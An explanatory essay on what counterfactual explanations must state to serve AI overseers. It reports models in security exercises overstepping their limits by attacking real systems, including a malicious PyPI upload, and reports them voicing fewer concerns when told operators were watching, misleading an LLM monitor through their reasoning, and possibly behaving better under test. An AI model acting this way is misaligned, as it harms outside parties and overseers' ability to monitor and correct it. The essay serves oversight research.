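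A bank could test its own reviewers for this with a design like the one in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026). Clinicians chose insulin doses first on their own, then with an AI's recommended dose, and finally with an explanation as well. Without telling the clinicians, the researchers shuffled the explanations in ten cases so that they attributed the recommended dose to the wrong features. The bank's reviewers could judge past applications in the same three steps, with some valid counterfactuals and some that the bank knows to be invalid. If the reviewers accepted both equally often, the explanations would be influencing them whether true or not.

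## What a counterfactual explanation must state to serve an overseer

Before relying on the sentence "Had your savings been $30,000, you would have been approved", a reviewer has to know whether it is a claim about the model or about the process that the model predicts. König and colleagues argue that this should depend on the explanation's purpose. People who contest a decision want to know whether it was correct by legal, moral or common-sense standards, so they need a more complete explanation that reflects the model's rationale. People deciding how to act need more selective advice that is true to the process the model predicts, including facts outside the model such as how a raise affects savings and which things a person can change.

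An overseer's work is usually closer to contesting a decision. König and colleagues point out that explanations can also help whoever is responsible for a model find violations of legal or moral standards. Explanations for this purpose need to be complete. Sensible advice would leave out the safety deposit box, but a reviewer who isn't told about it will miss the fault.

But some of an overseer's questions are about the world rather than the model. Rerunning the model can show that it uses postcodes, but an overseer has to know the city to see that postcodes stand in for group membership. A reviewer who approves the bank's refusal letters also has to judge whether the advice in them would work.

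### What to specify

The bank's sentence leaves much of its meaning for the reader to guess. A complete statement would specify:

- what changes, which may be an entry on the form, a fact in the world such as the money in the account, or something inside the model
- what stays the same, such as the other entries or the applicant's habits
- what may change as a result, such as savings after a raise
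- which decision would replace the actual one
- how certain the claim is and what it assumes
- whether anyone has tested it by rerunning the model, and on which version.

Changes inside a model are the least familiar of these. Researchers can switch off parts of a language model or alter the internal activity that represents a concept. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) examines how a sentence from a model would have read if someone had made such a change before the model wrote it.

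The explanation must also state what the decision would have been instead. A refusal could have been an approval, an approval at a higher interest rate, or a request for more documents, and "You would have got a different decision" could mean any of these.

For the savings entry, a complete statement might read, "If the savings entry had been $30,000 and every other entry had stayed the same, the current model would have approved this application. We reran the model on the changed form and it did." For a raise, it might read, "If you got a raise to $85,000, we expect your savings to grow to $28,000, and the model would then approve you. This assumes that you save 30 percent of extra pay." For the second statement, a rerun can confirm that the model approves a form with $85,000 in pay and $28,000 in savings, but not that the applicant would ever have those amounts.

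König and colleagues add that advice should either hold indefinitely or carry a clear expiry date, because people need time to act on it.

### When the model's answer is partly random

The bank's formula always gives the same answer to the same form, but a language model may give different answers to the same prompt. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, a neural network gives every possible next token a probability, and then a separate procedure, the sampler, draws one at random.

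Suppose the bank's language model approves the applicant's form 20 percent of the time and otherwise refuses it. If the savings entry were $30,000, it would approve the form 60 percent of the time. The model refused her when she applied. The claim that it would have approved her with $30,000 could mean that her chance of approval would have risen from 20 to 60 percent. It could also mean that the same random draw, applied to the changed form, would have produced an approval.

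*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a model that says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If one replaces "blue" with "purple" and the model continues with fresh random draws, it might thank the user for asking and not mention where the colour occurs. If the sampler instead reuses its original random draws, the model might add that purple is the colour of lavender.

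An ordinary sampler does not determine what it would have drawn from different probabilities. Chatzi and colleagues therefore treat it as part of a structural causal model, in which the token depends on the probabilities and on background noise. They use a rule called Gumbel-Max, which gives each option its own random noise and picks the option with the highest value of

log(probability) + noise.

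Suppose the noise was 0.50 for "refuse" and 1.20 for "approve" when the applicant applied. With the same noise, the two forms give the following results.

| Form | Refuse | Approve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual savings | −0.22 + 0.50 = 0.28 | −1.61 + 1.20 = −0.41 | Refused |
| Savings of $30,000 | −0.92 + 0.50 = −0.42 | −0.51 + 1.20 = 0.69 | Approved |

For this draw, the higher savings would have got her the loan. But with noise of 1.00 for "refuse" and 0.30 for "approve", the model would have refused both forms.

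To find out which draw occurred, the bank needs a record of it. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each step, which takes little memory and lets them recreate the noise. They note that restarting with the same random seed is not enough if the two inputs contain different numbers of tokens. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* instead infers the possible noise afterwards from the text the model wrote.

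If the bank has no record, it can still calculate a probability. Under the Gumbel-Max rule, any draw on which the model refuses the form with $30,000 is also one on which it refuses the actual form, because the change only makes approval more likely. The model refuses both forms on 40 percent of draws and the actual form on 80 percent. So in half of the cases where the model refused her, it would have approved her on the same draw with $30,000 in savings.

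The 50 percent figure depends on the sampler. Another sampler might draw a number between 0 and 1 and pick the more probable option if the number is below that option's probability. It would refuse the actual form when the number is below 0.8 and approve the changed form when the number is below 0.6. If it refused her, the number was below 0.8, so the chance that it would have approved her with $30,000 is 0.6/0.8, or 75 percent. The two samplers refuse each form at the same rate, so no number of fresh runs would show which one was in use. Chatzi and colleagues prefer Gumbel-Max because it keeps the original token unless the change makes that token relatively less likely. They warn that this property can fail when the sampler considers only the most probable tokens, as is common in practice.

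*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that counterfactuals of this kind always make the observed token more probable. In the loan case, the system has a 50 percent chance of refusing the changed form with the same draw and a 40 percent chance with a fresh one. An overseer who asks whether a system would have acted differently will therefore get an answer biased towards what it actually did.

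The change in probability is the better meaning for most of an overseer's questions. The next applicant will get a fresh draw, and anyone with access to the model can estimate the probability by running it repeatedly. The same-draw meaning suits questions about one past decision, if the bank saved the noise and knows how its sampler works.

The explanation should also give the probability that the model approves the unchanged form. If a reviewer reruns the model once with $30,000 in savings and it approves, the change may not be the reason, since the model approves the original form one time in five. With 50 runs of each form, the reviewer would measure a gap of about 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18. Detecting a rise from 20 to 25 percent would take around 1,000 runs of each. An overseer may care more about the 20 percent approval rate than about any counterfactual,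 because it means the outcome of some applications depends on chance.

The bank could reduce this luck by lowering the model's temperature so that it nearly always chooses its most probable token, but Chatzi and colleagues cite evidence that language models perform worse without randomness. Reruns have to use the same temperature as the bank's real decisions.

### Which explanation suits which task

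An overseer has several jobs, and each calls for a different change and a different check.

| Task | What to change | What may follow from it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding improper grounds | Each entry on the form, including those the applicant cannot change | Nothing | Rerun the model |
| Finding proxies | Membership of a group | Features that group affects, such as postcode | Rerun the model on inputs from a causal model |
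| Predicting later decisions | Several entries, over the range that future cases will cover | Whatever varies together in real cases | Predict new cases, then run the model on them |
| Advising affected people | Something the person can do | All its effects, including those on the fact being predicted | Causal knowledge, then follow-up |
| Reviewing an incident | What the system had seen or been told at a chosen moment | Its later reasoning and actions | Many reruns from that moment, with and without the change |

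An explanation that suits one job can mislead in another. The safety deposit box explanation, for example, would mislead the applicant if a reviewer passed it on as advice.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* showed that a language model's explanations of its own decisions can help predict its later ones, but a reviewer should first test such explanations on past applications.

An incident review can also backtrack from the outcome to earlier circumstances that would have prevented it. Investigators then have to decide how far back to go. The earlier the change, the more of the system's later behaviour can differ, and the more of the surrounding world they have to reconstruct.

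### Would the models have stopped if they had believed the systems were real?

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computer systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's computers and find a piece of secret information. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

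Anthropic examined three of the incidents in depth. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model lost its assigned target when the machine shut down, and then attacked unrelated systems nearby. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one.

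Mythos 5 and the research model repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the internet they had reached was a simulation. In July, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed this. It later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. The question for an overseer is whether the models would have stopped if they had believed the systems were real.

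Anthropic's researchers cut each transcript off at a chosen point, edited it, and let the model continue many times. In some tests they changed the evidence, such as the security certificate a website returned. In others they added a sentence to the model's reasoning. The table gives the main results.

| Model | Edit to the transcript | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the upload | None | Acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time |
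| | Evidence that the system was real | About the same |
| | A line stating outright that the host was real | Never used the original route; looked for a simulated one 22% of the time |
| Research model, on seeing a real company's name | None | Backed off within 10 actions 5.5% of the time |
| | A neutral sentence in its reasoning | Backed off 14% of the time |
| | "Real" in its reasoning | Backed off 100% of the time |
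| | "Simulated" in its reasoning | Never backed off |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | None | Engaged with its system 69% of the time |
| | A record showing an established business | 67% |
| | A banner forbidding access | 23%, nearly always only reading |
| | A note from the operator forbidding access | Never |

Adding new evidence changes the model's belief only if the model draws the right conclusion from it. This resembles a backtracking counterfactual, which changes the background and lets the effects follow. Writing a sentence into the model's reasoning is more like an intervention, because it inserts the conclusion regardless of the evidence.

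The intervention gives the clearest result for the research model, which always backed off when its reasoning was edited to state that the systems were real. But that statement may have worked partly as a hint about what to do, and even a neutral sentence raised the rate of backing off from 5.5 to 14 percent. The comparison with neutral text is therefore more informative than the one with no edit.

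The results for Mythos 5 are harder to interpret. When it was about to commit to the upload, evidence that the system was real raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but its actions hardly changed. It may have come to believe that the system was real and carried on anyway, or it may have mentioned the possibility while still thinking a simulation more likely. In one run it wrote that it might be seeing the real thing or a very complete simulation, and proceeded. Only the outright statement, which left little room for doubt, made it abandon its route.

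Opus 4.7 already believed the target was real. It wrote that the website was real, and when researchers paused the transcript and asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89 percent of the time. It attacked anyway, apparently because it took the company to be part of the exercise. Evidence that it lacked permission changed its behaviour substantially, but evidence of realism did not. A reviewer who tested only whether the model would have stopped if it had thought the target was real would have missed the effect of evidence about permission.

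The explanation must also define "stopped". When Anthropic showed the research model only unmistakable evidence that the systems were real, the model never tried to attack them, but it always began looking for other targets that might be simulated. Whether it would have stopped depends on whether the word means leaving that target alone or giving up the task.

The model did give up when Anthropic's researchers added an instruction that it could end the task with a command, without penalty, if the environment had failed. With that instruction, it quit every time within four steps of discovering that its target was gone. This counterfactual may be more useful than the one about belief for preventing another incident, because a developer can provide an exit command more easily than control what a model believes.

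The research model's withdrawal also depended partly on chance, so it is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. In the actual incident, the model recognised a real company and withdrew. When researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, it never withdrew, so recognition mattered. But with the real name, it withdrew within ten actions in only about one run in 18. If every further ten actions gave it the same independent chance of withdrawing, it would withdraw within 100 actions 43 percent of the time. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and notes that if they are strongly correlated, the model might continue indefinitely.

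The models' answers to hypothetical questions are weaker evidence. Anthropic asked the research model whether it would take its next step if it were certain that the target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said it would not, but in 210 of those cases it went on with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do. The answers therefore gave no protection, though this does not show that they were false, because the model had not accepted the condition in the question.

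In a separate incident, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. This suggests that mistaken belief was not the whole problem for Mythos 5.

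A more decisive test would have to change the belief, confirm the change without relying on the model's own words, and start before the model had committed to a course of action. Anthropic's edited transcripts kept the earlier harmful actions, which seem to matter. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 immediately 90 percent of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if the model had thought the internet was real from the beginning. Anthropic's researchers also disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

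### Explainers with an interest in the outcome

The person or organization that writes an explanation may benefit from how the overseer reads it. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant, and either higher savings or a safety deposit box alone would have reversed the refusal. If the bank is under investigation, it would rather mention savings, and rerunning the decision with higher savings will not reveal that the box would also have reversed it.

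Overseers can avoid this by deciding in advance which entries to change and how to measure distance, and by asking for every result, including those where the decision stayed the same. On a form with 30 entries, a program can change each entry in turn, so nobody has to suspect beforehand that the safety deposit box matters. Testing every pair takes another 435 runs for each applicant, even with only one alternative value per entry. If the model's answers vary randomly, each test needs many repetitions.

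A language model's account of itself can also depend on its audience. Anthropic interrupted Mythos 5's transcript to ask whether the model's actions could cause real harm. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers, but in 27 percent when the question promised that the operators would not read them. Anthropic says the effect is not large, but thinks it suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with people.

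The model's account of its actions also misled a monitor. Anthropic had a monitor based on another language model review the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when it could not. A human reviewer could guard against this by judging a system's actions before reading its explanation of them.

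Reruns can also mislead, because a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic warns that more capable models may notice evaluations and behave better during them. A rerun would then make a change appear to prevent a bad decision when it does so only under test. In these incidents, the error could be the opposite, since a model that thinks nothing is real may take more risks. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

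Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in such tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems sensible, because Mythos 5's reasoning also mentioned a simulation when it was on the real internet. The difficulty is smaller for loans, because a loan application is much easier to fake than several hours of the internet. An altered application looks like any other, and the bank can mix it in with ordinary ones.

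### What reruns can settle, and tools that read internal states

Rerunning a particular version of a model on a changed input shows whether its decision changes, and many reruns show how often, but they don't show how the model reaches its decisions. If adding a safety deposit box to a form turns refusals into approvals, the model might treat the box as a sign of wealth, or it might have learned only that forms listing one get approved. A reviewer would expect different decisions about other signs of wealth depending on which explanation is right.

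Developers increasingly want to read a model's internal states directly. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another reason is that investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" or which circumstances drove its decision.

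Anthropic used one such tool in its assessment of the incidents. The tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), consists of two copies of a language model trained together, one to describe a snapshot of the model's internal activity in ordinary language and the other to rebuild the activity from that description. If the rebuilt activity is close to the original, the description must have carried information about it. But the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. The tool has revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 apparently recognised that it was being evaluated without saying so.

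In the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning for 234 actions described the environment as simulated. For 44 of them (19 percent), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence of unspoken doubt, because the tool's descriptions can contain fabrications. Some descriptions also indicated that the model was building a justification for continuing, but this may only reflect what it was visibly writing.

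Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Reading a model's internal states also cannot establish a counterfactual claim by itself. If a tool indicates that the model represented the internet as real, an investigator would still have to alter that representation and continue the run to learn whether it affected the attack. The methods Anthropic lists for its assessment include reading internal states, but not altering them.

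Anthropic most trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about resampling and internal states, though neither relies on the model's account of itself. Within these limits, it is most confident in comparisons between conditions, such as the same transcript with and without an edit. Such a comparison is also the most direct evidence for an overseer with a counterfactual question, because it shows what the model does when the change is made.

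### What Article 14 asks of overseers

A counterfactual explanation mainly helps overseers interpret the output correctly, which is one of the abilities that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires of them. A reviewer who mistakes the savings statement for a rule about all applicants, or for advice about repaying loans, has misinterpreted the output, even if the statement is true.

A bank could test this before the duty takes effect in December 2027 by showing reviewers a fully specified statement and asking them what the model would decide about the next applicant, what the refused applicant should do, and what remains unknown.

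Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stop a system, which depends on timing as well as authority. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the models alternated between reasoning and acting with no human turns. Even a perfect explanation of an action would have been useless during those hours unless someone was there to read it and could shut the run down.
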